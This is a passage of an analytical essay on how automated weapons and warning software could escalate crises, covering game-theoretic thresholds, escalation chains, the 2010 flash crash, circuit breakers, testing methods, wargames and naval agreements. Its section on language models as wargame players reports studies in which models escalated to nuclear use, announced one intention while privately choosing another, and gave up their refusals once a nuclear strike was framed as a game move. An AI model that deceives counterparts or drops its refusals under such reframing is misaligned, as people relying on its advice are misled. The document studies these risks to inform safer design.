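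Software that learns its own tactics makes the list of triggers harder to write. Leys points to AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go only by playing against itself. It beat a version trained on human games by 100 games to none, using strategies that experts had not seen. If a swarm learned to fight that way, its own commanders might not understand its manoeuvres, and the rival's software would be even less likely to interpret them correctly.

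Altmann and Sauer conclude that nobody can foresee or test every outcome of such an encounter beforehand, but a designer can still rule some out. For example, a fixed limit outside the learned part of the software could prevent the swarm from firing in response to any enemy manoeuvre.

### Each side's fear of the other's fear

Governments with hours to think can fall into a similar trap. Suppose each of two states puts these values on the outcomes of a crisis:

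| | Rival holds | Rival strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Own side holds | 0 | −100 |
| Own side strikes | −20 | −60 |

A state that strikes a rival who would have held back loses 20, for instance through retaliation by the weapons that survive. Let *q* be the chance that the rival is about to strike. On average, a state loses 100*q* by holding and 20 × (1 − *q*) + 60*q*, or 20 + 40*q*, by striking. Striking has the smaller expected loss when *q* is above one-third. A state that puts the chance at 40% expects to lose 40 by holding and 36 by striking, so it strikes, even though both states like peace best.

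The rival can make the same calculation. If it suspects that the first state is close to its threshold, it raises its own estimate of the chance of attack, and the first state has to allow for that in turn. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, examined whether these compounding fears could act as a "multiplier" that enlarges a small initial chance of attack, even when both players are rational and understand their predicament.

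A simple example shows how much depends on the strength of the reaction. Suppose each state has a 10% chance of striking for reasons of its own, such as a false alarm, and each percentage point of perceived danger from the rival adds half a point to its own chance of striking. The estimates rise from 10% to 15% and 17.5%, and level off at 20%, below the one-third threshold. If each point adds 0.8 points instead, the estimates rise from 10% to 18%, 24% and 30%, and pass one-third at the next step, without any new evidence about either side's intentions. They would eventually level off at 50%, but the payoffs already favour striking before then.

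Warning software could produce the same spiral. A rival may raise its alert level only because it saw the first side do so. If the software treats that rise as evidence of an attack, it is counting a reaction to its own side's alert as new information. A designer can reduce this error by having the software record its own force's recent actions and give little weight to rival moves that look like replies to them.

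Protecting weapons makes the trap harder to fall into. Schelling, in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, wanted forces that would not have to "go off like a match in a fireworks factory" when warning lights flashed. If better shelters cut the loss from being struck first from 100 to 70, striking first makes sense only when 70*q* exceeds 20 + 40*q*, or when *q* is above 67%. Even the spiral that levels off at 50% would then stop short of war. The real gain is probably smaller, because shelters would also reduce the loss when both sides strike. If that loss fell from 60 to 50, the threshold would be 50%. Shelters also give the rival less reason to strike first, because its strike would destroy less and provoke more retaliation. If its loss from striking first rose from 20 to 50, its threshold would rise from 33% to 56%.

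The same reasoning can favor larger arsenals, contrary to the usual case for disarmament. In *The strategy of conflict*, Schelling (1980) planned a limit on missile numbers by starting with how many would survive an enemy's first strike. Suppose an attacker can destroy 90% of the other side's missiles. If each side has 200, about 20 survive to retaliate. If each has 20, only two survive, so striking first looks much safer.

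Swarms may lower the threshold by reducing what a state loses by striking first. Altmann and Sauer argue that autonomous swarms would tempt states to attack first because they put no soldiers at risk, cost little and are hard to defend against. In the first table, cutting the loss from striking first from 20 to 5 lowers the threshold from one-third to one-ninth. If striking first brought a gain, it would be the better choice whatever the rival did, a situation game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. A paper in The Forge, an Australian military publication, uses the prisoner's dilemma to explain why rivals might escalate pre-emptively. With Schelling's kind of fear, a state that is sure of the rival's restraint prefers to hold back, so evidence of restraint can prevent a war. Such evidence cannot prevent war in a prisoner's dilemma, because striking is still the better choice against a restrained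 rival.

### How one incident becomes many

Once somebody has fired, whether the exchange dies out or grows depends on how many further acts of force each act draws in reply, on average. If the average is 0.8, one incident leads to 0.8 replies, those lead to 0.64 more, and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − 0.8), or five acts including the first. If the average is 1.1, each round is larger than the one before. The tenth round of replies contains 2.6 acts on average, and the fiftieth, which comes in less than a minute at one round per second, contains 117.

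Those are averages, and individual cases vary by chance. If the number of replies follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1.1, about 82% of chains die out by themselves and the other 18% keep growing. A few clashes that died out are therefore weak evidence that the next one will.

The two sides can have different averages, and the product of those averages determines whether the fighting dies out or grows. Suppose the northern side answers each southern act with 0.5 acts on average, and the southern side answers each northern act with 1.1. Each full exchange then multiplies the fighting by 0.5 × 1.1, or 0.55, so it dies out. If the southern side fired first, there would be 3.3 acts in all, on average, and the north would suffer two attacks for each one it made. Restraint by one side can therefore be enough to end the fighting without any agreement. But if the southern side answered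 each act with 2.5, the product would be 1.25 and the fighting would grow despite the north's restraint.

Altmann and Sauer recount how two booksellers' pricing programs on Amazon kept reacting to each other in 2011 until an out-of-print biology textbook was priced at $23.7 million. Simple rules can produce such a rise. If one program always charges 1% less than its competitor and the other always charges 25% more, each exchange multiplies the price by about 1.24 (0.99 × 1.25). The price keeps rising because this product is above one, as the 1% cut is far too small to offset the 25% increase. A $100 book would pass $23 million after about 58 exchanges.

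For a swarm, the average number of replies to a shot depends heavily on how many drones see it. If ten drones see it and each has a 15% chance of firing back, the shot draws 1.5 replies on average. If the swarm assigns only one of them to respond, the average falls to 0.15. Assigning one drone requires communication, so a designer also has to decide what the drones do when they are jammed. If each then acts alone, the average returns to 1.5 just when mistakes are more likely. A safer default would be to fire only at incoming projectiles.

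The average may also change during a crisis, so a rule that looks safe at the start may be unsafe an hour later. The average could fall as weapons run out or rise as each side becomes surer that it is at war. If it starts at 0.8 and rises by 0.1 each round, the fighting shrinks to 0.72 acts in the second and third rounds, then grows larger than the original incident by the sixth.

Delay alone slows the exchange but does not reduce the damage. Twenty one-second steps take 20 seconds. If one side waits a minute before each of its ten steps, the twenty steps take about ten minutes and do the same damage. The wait helps only if somebody uses it to find out what happened and call off some of the replies. Suppose each side's replies are 1.1 times as large as the attacks they answer, and the northern side cancels half of its replies after checking. A full exchange then multiplies the fighting by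 about 0.6 instead of 1.2.

Two incidents described in The Forge show how people can use the time before a response to limit escalation. In 2019, after Iran shot down an American Global Hawk surveillance drone, President Trump ordered a strike and cancelled it less than an hour before it was due. The United States instead launched cyberattacks on Iranian radars and missile batteries. In February 2018, Israel shot down an armed Iranian drone that had entered its airspace from Syria, then bombed the base it had come from. Syrian missiles brought down an Israeli F-16 during that raid, and Israel struck Syrian air defences and positions near Damascus. People made these decisions and the exchange still escalated, so human control does not guarantee restraint. However, the escalation was slow enough for Russia to intervene, which eventually ended the exchange.

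The Forge argues that uncrewed weapons made both incidents more likely, because leaders take risks with drones that they would not take with pilots. It also reports research by Erik Lin-Greenberg, based partly on wargames, which found that states retaliate less strongly for a lost drone than for a crewed aircraft. Drones may therefore cause more incidents but less retaliation after each one, and the chain model can compare the two effects. If each act draws an average of 0.8 replies, ten incidents lead to 50 acts. If drones lower the average to 0.5, it takes 25 incidents to reach the same total. On these invented figures, drones would have to make incidents two and a half times as common before they did more harm than good.

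### What stopped the 2010 flash crash

The best-documented runaway reaction between automatic rules happened in the American stock market. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, share indices that were already down more than 4% that day fell another 5 to 6% within minutes and then recovered almost as quickly, according to the official findings quoted by TraderPlanet. Writers on autonomous weapons often cite a fall of 9 or 10% in minutes, which seems to include the earlier decline.

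The staffs of the US futures and securities regulators investigated the crash in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (CFTC and SEC, 2010). It began when a large investor set a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which follow the S&P 500 share index and were worth about $4 billion in total. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that the program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Tying sales to volume is normally a sensible precaution, since a busy market can absorb more. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, first bought the contracts, then began selling them and trading them rapidly with one another. This was sensible for each trader too, because none wanted to be left holding a falling asset. But their trades raised the volume, which made the selling program sell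 faster. If volume doubled from 50,000 contracts a minute to 100,000, the program would sell 9,000 contracts in the next minute instead of 4,500, even if no new buyer had appeared.

Within 13 minutes the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. *The Flash Crash*, a later article in the *Journal of Finance*, quotes the official finding that offers to buy had by then shrunk to less than 1% of their level that morning. At 2:45:28 p.m. the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software paused E-mini trading for five seconds. IFM (2011), a financial training institute, explains that traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but the exchange carried out none of them. Selling pressure then eased, buyers came back and the price recovered, although the selling program ran for another six minutes, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The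 timing is strong evidence that the pause helped. Five seconds was enough because the exchange had stopped everyone at once, and buyers could use the time to return.

The pause did not cover shares, where a second crisis began at about the same time. Trading firms had set their systems to stop trading when prices moved too far. Withdrawing protected each firm but left fewer buyers for the rest. The SEC, the securities regulator, later worked with the exchanges on pauses for individual shares. A military designer faces the same problem if a limit on two swarms leaves their motherships, missile batteries and cyber units free to keep reacting.

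The official lessons from the crash, reprinted in the blog post *SEC CFTC issues report on May 6 2010* (2010), blame the interaction between the selling program and other trading algorithms. No single program had to malfunction, which makes the crash a better warning for military designers. Bart Chilton, a commissioner at the futures regulator, wrote in *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit", and pointed to bad economic news from Europe and a shortage of buyers before the big sale. *Preventing a flash war*, by Kyle Brown, Julian Gould and Jesse Hamilton for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, draws too simple a lesson when it calls high-frequency trading the crash's primary driver.

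### Why rival states cannot call a halt

An exchange can stop a crash because every trade passes through its computers. Traders accept its authority in return for access to the market, and they know that a pause applies to their competitors too. Altmann and Sauer point out that no similar authority exists between states. The United Nations Security Council can demand a ceasefire, but any of its five permanent members can veto the demand, and it could not meet within seconds. Russia could help end the fighting in 2018 because it had influence in Syria and could talk to Israel. In a clash between the United States and China, no outside power would have comparable influence over both sides.

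Brown, Gould and Hamilton also see the lack of central control as the main obstacle. They suggest that a treaty could require every autonomous weapon and military decision aid to contain a circuit breaker. It would respond to an "escalation metric" based on, for example, the number of combatants, the number of fronts and the variety of weapons in use. If the metric rose too fast, all sides' offensive operations would pause or shrink, but surveillance would continue so that commanders could see what was happening.

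The three concede that an aggressor might reach its goals without tripping the breaker, and that defenders might suffer short-term defeats. A more serious problem is that each state would have to measure the fighting for itself and trust its rival's breaker to work. A state that paused while its rival kept fighting would get the worst payoff in the table above, −100. As precedent, the three cite the body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons, but its inspectors have weeks to look for stockpiles, whereas states relying on a breaker would have to establish within a second whether a piece of software had stopped firing.

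A state can fit a breaker to its own weapons without waiting for a treaty. For instance, the northern swarm might be allowed three shots at enemy drones before a commander must renew its permission. A southern swarm that fires only in reply then has at most three shots to answer, and the exchange soon ends. If the southern swarm keeps firing with nothing to reply to, that is evidence that the attack is deliberate. An enemy who knew about the limit could try to exhaust it, so the limit should not apply to intercepting incoming weapons. With that exception, a one-sided breaker looks more practical than a shared one and, judging by the chain model, would often be enough.

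### Arguments that automation could calm a crisis

Some specialists think these dangers are exaggerated. Michael Horowitz sets out both sides in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, and admits there is not yet enough evidence to settle the matter. He says faster warning software could give leaders more time to think. That may be true for long-range missiles, but the software would add little time when swarms are 300 metres apart. And if one side uses the time it saves to fire sooner, the other side has less time than before.

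Another argument, which Altmann and Sauer attribute to some supporters, is that weapons without emotions or an instinct for self-preservation could delay returning fire. A commander with no crew at risk can accept a first loss more easily, and Leys's proposal that swarms absorb the first blow depends on this. But drones also reduce the losses from striking first. If they reduced every loss in the payoff table by the same proportion, the threshold for striking would stay at one-third. They raise it only if they reduce the loss from being struck by more than they reduce the loss from striking. The benefit therefore has to come from the rule, not from the drones alone.

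Horowitz also expects leaders to delegate less when the risk is plain. Militaries want weapons that work, test them heavily and dislike giving up control, above all over nuclear weapons. In 2016 the general in charge of American bombers said he wanted a crew aboard the new B-21 for nuclear missions. Horowitz considers Russia a large exception, because President Vladimir Putin announced an uncrewed nuclear-armed underwater vehicle in 2018. He also expects people to trust a new technology too much at first, then too little, and only later as much as its performance justifies. The danger is greatest in the early period, when militaries are enthusiastic enough to use software that is not yet reliable.

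This caution is strongest where the stakes are most obvious. Navies already let guns fire automatically at incoming missiles, and a drone swarm may look like a modest extension of that. The risk that two such swarms will interact badly is much harder to see than the risk of a computer launching nuclear missiles, so people are less likely to hold back because of it.

The strongest evidence for the optimists is historical. Horowitz and colleagues know of no accidental war, although they find cases of unintended escalation, which they divide into two kinds. In accidental escalation, a state does something it did not intend, for example because a weapon malfunctions. In inadvertent escalation, it acts on purpose without knowing that it has crossed a line that matters to the other side. The sequence between the two swarms contains both, since the scattering was deliberate and nobody on the northern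 side knew it would count as an attack. Horowitz and colleagues also cite an article by the political scientist Dan Reiter whose title says that pre-emptive wars "almost never happen". Such wars do occur, though, and Leys notes that lawyers often treat Israel's 1967 attack on the Egyptian army massing at its border as the classic modern example of anticipatory self-defence.

A record of crises without an accidental war is reassuring only about similar crises. Even a hundred of them would be compatible with a risk of up to 3% in each, at 95% confidence. More importantly, people had time to stop in those crises. Two swarms at close range would remove that time from the opening exchange, though people would still have time to stop afterward. If the swarms can destroy only each other, both governments will have lost only drones and can still decide, as Trump did in 2019, that the loss is not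 worth a war. If the rules also let the swarms fire at crewed ships or bases, people may be dead before anyone has made a decision, which would make restraint far harder.

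## Testing the rules without the other side

A state can find many of the faults in a response rule without its rival's help. The tests run roughly from cheap to expensive, so that software that breaks its own instructions is caught before admirals use it in a wargame. Before the first test, the designers have to write down what counts as a failure, or they will be tempted to explain failures away. For the frigate and the drone swarms, a reasonable list would include any shot when nobody has attacked and any shot at a crewed ship or aircraft without a commander's permission. It would also include any real missile that gets through because the software withheld fire, since otherwise a rule that never fired would pass every test.

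### Checking the logic

A model checker is a program that searches for any sequence of events that would lead another program to a forbidden action. Suppose the frigate's rule depends on four kinds of warning, three possible reports from a second sensor (attack, no attack or no answer), three replies from the commander (yes, no or no answer) and whether the data link is working. That makes 72 combinations, which an engineer could check by hand. But the order of events also matters, and if any of the 72 combinations can occur at each step, there are about 4 billion billion possible sequences of ten steps. To keep the search manageable, the checker stores each situation it reaches and never explores the same one twice.

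When the checker finds a fault, it prints the steps that led to it. For example, the swarm may fire three shots before a commander has to renew its permission. If a software restart sets the count back to zero, the printout might list three shots, a restart and three more shots. Engineers easily miss faults like this because each instruction looks sensible by itself.

Passing this check shows only that the rule follows its instructions. If the tracking software labels an airliner as a missile, a frigate can obey every instruction and still shoot the airliner down, killing everyone aboard. Software that learned its behaviour from examples is usually too large to check this way, although engineers can check a fixed limit they have placed on it.

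### Replaying past alarms

Next, engineers can feed the software recordings of past alarms at their original speed. Good candidates are the American alarms of 1979 and 1980, the Soviet alarm of 1983 and the Norwegian rocket of 1995. The set should also include real test launches, so that software can't pass just because its threshold is set too high to reach. The software fails if it recommends a strike after any of the false alarms. Engineers should also record how close it came to recommending one, because a rule that estimated a 98% chance of attack in November 1979, against a threshold of 99%, would have passed by luck.

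There are too few serious alarms for this test to prove much. A rule that passes twenty replays could still fail 14% of the time, at 95% confidence. The engineers have also read about these alarms and may have written the rule to handle them, so someone else should hold back a few recordings. Replays also can't show how the other side would react. If the software turns the ship after 20 seconds, the recorded aircraft stays on its original course. Replays therefore test how software judges a warning, but not what happens once two sides respond to each other.

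### Running many simulated encounters

To test the rules without the other side, engineers need a simulated rival. For each run, the simulation sets the distance, the weather, the number of drones and the moment of a misleading glint, then plays out both sides' rules. Engineers should use several versions of the rival, such as one that follows the same rule, one that fires at sudden movements, one that never fires first and one that tries to exploit the waiting time. Besides recording outright failures, they should count how many shots are fired in reply to each shot and treat an average above one as a danger sign.

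If the rule fails in a fraction *p* of encounters, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance drops to 5%, which is close to 3/*n*. After 1,000 clean runs, the bound is about 0.3% per encounter. A long crisis might bring 200 encounters. If they are independent, the chance of at least one failure could be as high as 1 − (1 − 0.003)^200, or about 45%.

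| Clean runs | Highest failure rate per encounter (95% confidence) | Highest risk over 200 encounters |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | Over 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 45% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 6% |
| 60,000 | 0.005% | 1% |

These are the highest risks that the tests cannot rule out, so the true risk may be much lower. But a government that wants to show that the risk for the whole crisis is at most 1% needs about 60,000 runs without a failure. If one run fails, it needs about 94,000 in total to support the same claim. In practice the engineers would repair the rule and start counting again from zero, because the earlier runs tested a different rule. The runs also have to differ from one another, because 60,000 small variations on ten scenarios would be closer to ten tests than to 60,000.

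Computers make it practical to run this many encounters. If each encounter lasts two minutes, 60,000 of them take 2,000 hours at normal speed, which a hundred processors could complete in less than a day. Running the same number of live trials at ten a day would take 16 years.

Most random runs test easy cases. Suppose that one encounter in 1,000 combines a sun glint with jamming, and that the rule is most likely to fail then. Only about 60 of the 60,000 runs would include both. The engineers can instead run 3,000 encounters that all include both. If the rule never fails in these runs, its failure rate under those conditions is below 0.1%, which adds less than one in a million to the overall failure rate. In a crisis, though, jamming might be so common that one encounter in ten combined the two. The same test result would then be consistent with a 2% risk of failure over 200 encounters.

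These bounds hold only if the simulated rival behaves like the real one. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it doesn't, and that the rule would then fail in 1% of encounters. Over 200 encounters, the chance of at least one failure would then be 87%, so the overall risk is nearly 10% even after 60,000 runs without a failure. A million more runs against the same simulated rival would lower it by less than one percentage point. It is more useful to vary the rival widely and report the worst result instead of the average. If a rule is safe against nine plausible rivals but starts a battle with the tenth, its safety depends on the quality of the state's intelligence about its rival.

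### Inserting faults and deception

The simulated equipment works perfectly unless engineers introduce faults. They can cut off a radar, freeze a clock, delay messages or send the same track twice under different numbers. Faults often do the most damage in combination. Twenty kinds of fault make 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three, which is still few enough to simulate.

Past failures are some of the best faults to insert. If engineers had first fed random twos in place of zeros to NORAD's failed software fix of June 1980, they would probably have exposed its weakness. Because NORAD was prepared to read a lost sensor as a sign of attack, a designer should also cut a satellite feed during a simulated crisis and see whether the estimated probability of attack rises sharply.

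Some failures are easy to overlook because the software takes no wrong action. For example, a display has failed if it still shows 99% confidence ten seconds after its radar stopped working, even if no weapon fires.

Testing whether the software can be deceived requires human opponents. A team rewarded for making it fire will try false radio signals, decoys and drones that behave almost like missiles. Each success reveals a weakness, but testers cannot use a lack of successes to estimate the probability that a rival would succeed, because the team's tricks are not a random sample of what a rival might try. Cruz and colleagues spread their remedies for failures over five phases of a weapon's life, from the first concept to daily operation. These tests should also be spread over all five phases, since a software update in the tenth year can bring back a fault that engineers removed in the first.

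### Connecting the real equipment

In hardware-in-the-loop testing, engineers make the weapons safe and connect the real radar processor, network and weapon-control computer to a simulator. The simulator generates artificial echoes, and the equipment processes them as it would at sea.

This mainly reveals timing problems. Against the faster sea-skimming missile, the frigate's crew could wait 7 seconds. If a busy network takes 3 seconds longer than the designers assumed, only 4 are left, which is too short for a five-second check. Such a failure shows up as a late or missing message, perhaps once in several hundred runs. One set of equipment running day and night would need 83 days for 60,000 two-minute encounters, so engineers usually have to choose which ones to run, and the best choices are those that came closest to failing in simulation.

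Testing with artificial echoes can also cause the accident it is supposed to prevent, as test software did in November 1979. The test equipment therefore needs its own network, with no direct or indirect connection to a working command post.

### Putting commanders in a wargame

Software tests cannot show what people will do with a rule. Commanders may fail to notice a bad recommendation in the 38 seconds they have, or switch off a delay because they are frightened. A useful experiment would give half the teams a rule that delays the response and the other half a rule that triggers it at once, then present both groups with the same events. It would need about 80 teams in each group to reliably detect a drop from 40% to 20% in the share of teams that wrongly open fire. The best-known games were much smaller and covered broader questions.

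RAND ran a wargame for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). In its scenario, China dominated East Asia, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to counterbalance it, and all sides had autonomous weapons. According to an account published by the Japan-based Sasakawa Peace Foundation, China's AI system sent a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port, which bewildered the Americans. The blockade failed, and China turned to unrestricted submarine warfare. It sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship, then shot down uncrewed aircraft hunting its submarines. The United States and Japan responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths. China fired missiles at their fleets, the fleets withdrew, and China declared victory.

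Yuna Wong, the study's first author, had wondered whether robots might destroy one another without anybody caring. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), she recalls that the first deaths made it "a different game", and that the machines had escalated in ways people did not expect and could not manage. RAND lists the speed of autonomous systems as a cause of inadvertent escalation in the game, but the published sequence of moves shows little sign that speed played a part. The clearest causes there are an order that the other side could not interpret and the belief that sinking uncrewed ships was a minor matter.

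The game also complicates the usual case for human control. RAND concluded that escalation is least likely when people make the decisions and machines do the fighting. The American and Japanese side was closer to that arrangement than China was, yet it killed first. A single game cannot settle the point, since other players might have let the submarine go.

Players signalled resolve by changing how autonomous their weapons were. At one stage, the American and Japanese ships set their missile defences to fully automatic during an exercise, and China only watched. Commanders may therefore choose a setting for political reasons unrelated to the threat, so engineers have to test every setting the software offers.

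### The CSIS experiment

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* came closer to a controlled experiment. In 2023, its 29 players, who all had at least ten years' experience in national security, acted as the leaders of Green State, which had to protect a small ally from its nuclear-armed rival, Purple State. The researchers randomly assigned the players to two groups. One group received an estimate of how far Purple had built AI into its forces, while the other knew only that Purple had AI systems. Everything else was the same, including Purple's moves, which were scripted to escalate regardless of what the players did.

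In the first of three rounds, the players chose three responses from a menu of 24 diplomatic, informational, military and economic options. The second began with limited missile strikes on the ally, and the third with conventional strikes that also hit Green's early-warning radars and satellites. In the third round, the players who knew less about Purple's AI chose more aggressive conventional attacks, but the groups did not differ significantly in the instruments they chose, the force of their first responses, the parts of Purple's network they attacked or how likely they thought nuclear escalation was.

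CSIS takes this as evidence against the view that AI is inherently escalatory. But with about 15 people in each group, an experiment can reliably detect only a very large difference, such as 25% of players in one group and 75% in the other. The one significant result could also be due to chance. CSIS describes six main comparisons, and if AI made no difference and the comparisons were independent, at least one would look significant about a quarter of the time. Players also discussed the crisis within their groups, so their choices were probably not independent. CSIS asks for more players, more levels of AI and more people from outside the United States.

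The larger problem for a designer is that the experiment varied what players knew about a rival's AI but did not vary any response rule, and a scripted rival cannot calm down or be provoked. The players' discussions are more useful to a designer than the statistics. Some players worried that cutting Purple's communications would leave its software giving advice based on old data. Others wanted to spoof the software that advised Purple's leaders, to slow the crisis down. Both ideas belong on the list of faults to insert, because a rival's officers may have the same ideas.

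Wargames can also test machines on a smaller scale. *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020) changed the rules and combat statistics of a commercial board game to represent remotely operated and fully autonomous vehicles in company-sized battles. This lets officers explore how such vehicles might fight and how an enemy might jam them. But someone has to choose how often an autonomous vehicle hits its target, so the game's results cannot be evidence that the figure is right.

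### Language models as players

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can play through a crisis hundreds of times. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues had a single model play eight nations over 14 simulated days, starting from a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack. Each day, the nations chose actions from a fixed list, and a language model then described the new state of the world. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), a partial replication, actions scored from −2 for steps such as starting peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation. One nuclear action therefore outweighed 29 peace offers, and a high average could come from a few very hostile runs or many mildly hostile ones. The replication ran each simulation ten times, so even if none of the ten runs contained a nuclear strike, the true rate could be as high as 26%.

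Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play 21 games against each other as the leaders of two nuclear powers. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then privately chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. Both sides moved at once. They chose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and saw each option as a description without a number. For the analysis, Payne scored nuclear signalling at 125, the use of tactical nuclear weapons at 450, threats of strategic nuclear attack at 850 and all-out nuclear war at 1,000.

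Some scenarios ended at a fixed turn, and this changed how the models played:

| | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2: games won against other models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2: median of the highest level reached | 175 | 900 |
| GPT-5.2: games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | 17% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4: games won against other models | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |

If deadlines made no difference to GPT-5.2, a swing that large towards winning would happen by chance about 3% of the time. The deadlines came with particular scenarios, and Payne acknowledges that something else in those scenarios may explain part of the change. Still, GPT-5.2 would have looked like a cautious adviser in a test without a deadline.

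At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and no model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. By design, the program had a small chance of replacing a model's choice with a more violent one, and it told only that model. Such accidents happened at least once in 86% of games. The opponent could not tell an accident from a deliberate attack, and the model whose choice had been replaced sometimes planned to benefit from looking reckless instead of trying to explain. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lower level that an accident raised to 1,000, the level for all-out war. In a few footnotes, Payne describes these two cases as GPT-5.2's choices, which contradicts his main text.

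Studies comparing language models with people have had mixed results. According to Payne, a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues found the models significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026), both models and people chose more severe actions in the second round than in the first, and the human players fell in the middle of the range. Severity rose most for Gemini and Claude, but the statistical effect was strongest for Mistral, whose answers varied less.

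Small changes in a prompt's wording can matter as much as the choice of model. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, on a dispute over Greenland. All eight escalated more after prompts that primed them to think about coercion, and prompts that appealed to norms strongly reduced escalation. The paper counts harsh rhetoric and leaving an alliance as escalation, so its rates don't measure how readily the models would go to war.

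*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested nine models with prompts that differed only in language. Each model read the same nine rounds of worsening conflict and chose the tenth move. The rest of the title suggests that the models recommended a nuclear strike less often when asked in Japanese. The game had only one nuclear power, which could launch without fear of retaliation and would win by doing so, so the setting is a poor guide to a real crisis. More worryingly, several models refused to answer during the preparations when asked directly about a nuclear strike, but all of them took part once the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game.

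### Advisers and fixed rules

These model experiments all tested AI advisers, which interpret a situation described in words and propose an action. A fixed response rule takes a few defined inputs and always returns the same action for the same inputs. Its action does not vary with language, or become more aggressive near a deadline, unless somebody wrote that into the rule. The 95% figure from Payne's games is therefore not an estimate of how often the frigate's rule or the swarm's rule would fail.

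The experiments do matter if the rule uses an adviser's output as an input, for example as an estimate of hostile intent. Engineers can then describe the same situation to the adviser in a hundred ways, in several languages, with and without a deadline, and count a failure whenever the estimate changes enough to change the action. If there are many failures, the rule should not use the adviser's output at all.

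Designers may also want language models to play the rival in their simulations, since they are cheap to run and less predictable than a script. An article in War on the Rocks argues that such players need calibration first, and Payne agrees. His results show why, since a rival that never makes a concession will make almost any rule look dangerous, and the part of the rule meant to end the fighting will hardly ever come into use.

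### What games can prove when nobody can die

Players in a wargame may launch missiles out of curiosity or boredom. War on the Rocks lists this bias towards action among the weaknesses of wargames as evidence, along with small numbers of runs and uncontrolled variables. These are valid objections to using games for prediction. Nuclear weapons were used in nearly all of Payne's games, but no crisis between real nuclear powers has ended in their use. Payne suggests that the models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev, but also that eighty years may be too short a record to show how strong human restraint is. Under either explanation, a government could not use a game to estimate the probability of war.

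The objection is much weaker when the purpose is to find faults. Fear can change a commander's decisions but not how a fixed rule responds to a given set of inputs. If the rule fires at an airliner in one simulated run, and the same inputs could occur at sea, the designer has found a fault. Games are also good at producing inputs that the designer would never have tried. Probably nobody would have thought to test a blockade of one port by one ship, for example. In *The Serious Side of Gaming*, Wong cites Thomas Schelling's remark that even very intelligent people cannot list the things that have not occurred to them.

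A game may go well only because the players were calm or the simulated rival was too simple, so good results should count for less than bad ones. A designer should be ready to lengthen a waiting time after one bad game, but should not shorten it because several went well.

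## Agreeing on safer rules with a rival

A state that tests its response rule alone has to guess how the rival's forces will behave. An agreement can remove some of that guesswork. If two states agree to keep their drones at least 5 kilometres from each other's ships, and both comply, many of the most dangerous encounters in the simulations will no longer happen in practice.

A promise like this is a confidence-building measure, a step that states take together or alone to lower the risk of unintended war. *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), a study by the Washington think tank CNAS, divides these measures into exchanges of information, visits by observers or inspectors, "rules of the road" for military operations, and limits on what forces may do. Navies have the most experience with rules of the road, so their record is the best guide to what a rule for automated forces could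 achieve.

### Rules that navies already have

In May 1967 an American destroyer, the *Walker*, collided with Soviet warships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. Crews on both sides regularly cut across each other's bows, flew low over ships and pointed guns at them. In May 1972 the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement to stop this.

The agreement requires captains to follow the international rules for preventing collisions and to stay well clear of the other side's ships. They may not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at a passing ship, or shine searchlights at its bridge. Pilots may not simulate attacks on ships either. Each side normally announces dangerous activities on the high seas three to five days ahead. Naval attachés pass on complaints, and the two navies meet every year to review them. Moscow wanted fixed minimum distances,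 but Washington refused, so captains judge for themselves what counts as "well clear".

Most of the forbidden acts are deliberate false warnings. A gun swinging towards a ship looks the same whether or not its crew means to fire. Forbidding the gesture lowers the false-alarm rate by removing a cause of false alarms, which better sensors cannot do.

However, when an agreement makes threatening behaviour rarer, an accidental violation becomes more alarming than the same act was before. Suppose that one encounter in 10,000 is an attack, that half of all attacks begin with a sudden rush, and that harmless ships also rush in one encounter in 100. About 0.5% of rushes are then attacks. If an agreement makes harmless rushes ten times rarer, false alarms also fall tenfold, but almost 5% of the remaining rushes are attacks. CNAS similarly worries that in a crisis one side could treat a violation as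 grounds for escalating in return. A response rule should still require much more than a single violation before it allows a shot.

According to CNAS, the 1972 agreement reduced the number and severity of collisions and near misses but did not end them. In February 1988, Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships in Black Sea waters that Moscow claimed. Relations were already improving in 1972, so the agreement may not be the only reason for the calmer years. But the navies kept meeting after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, when the two governments cut many other contacts, which suggests that both found the arrangement useful.

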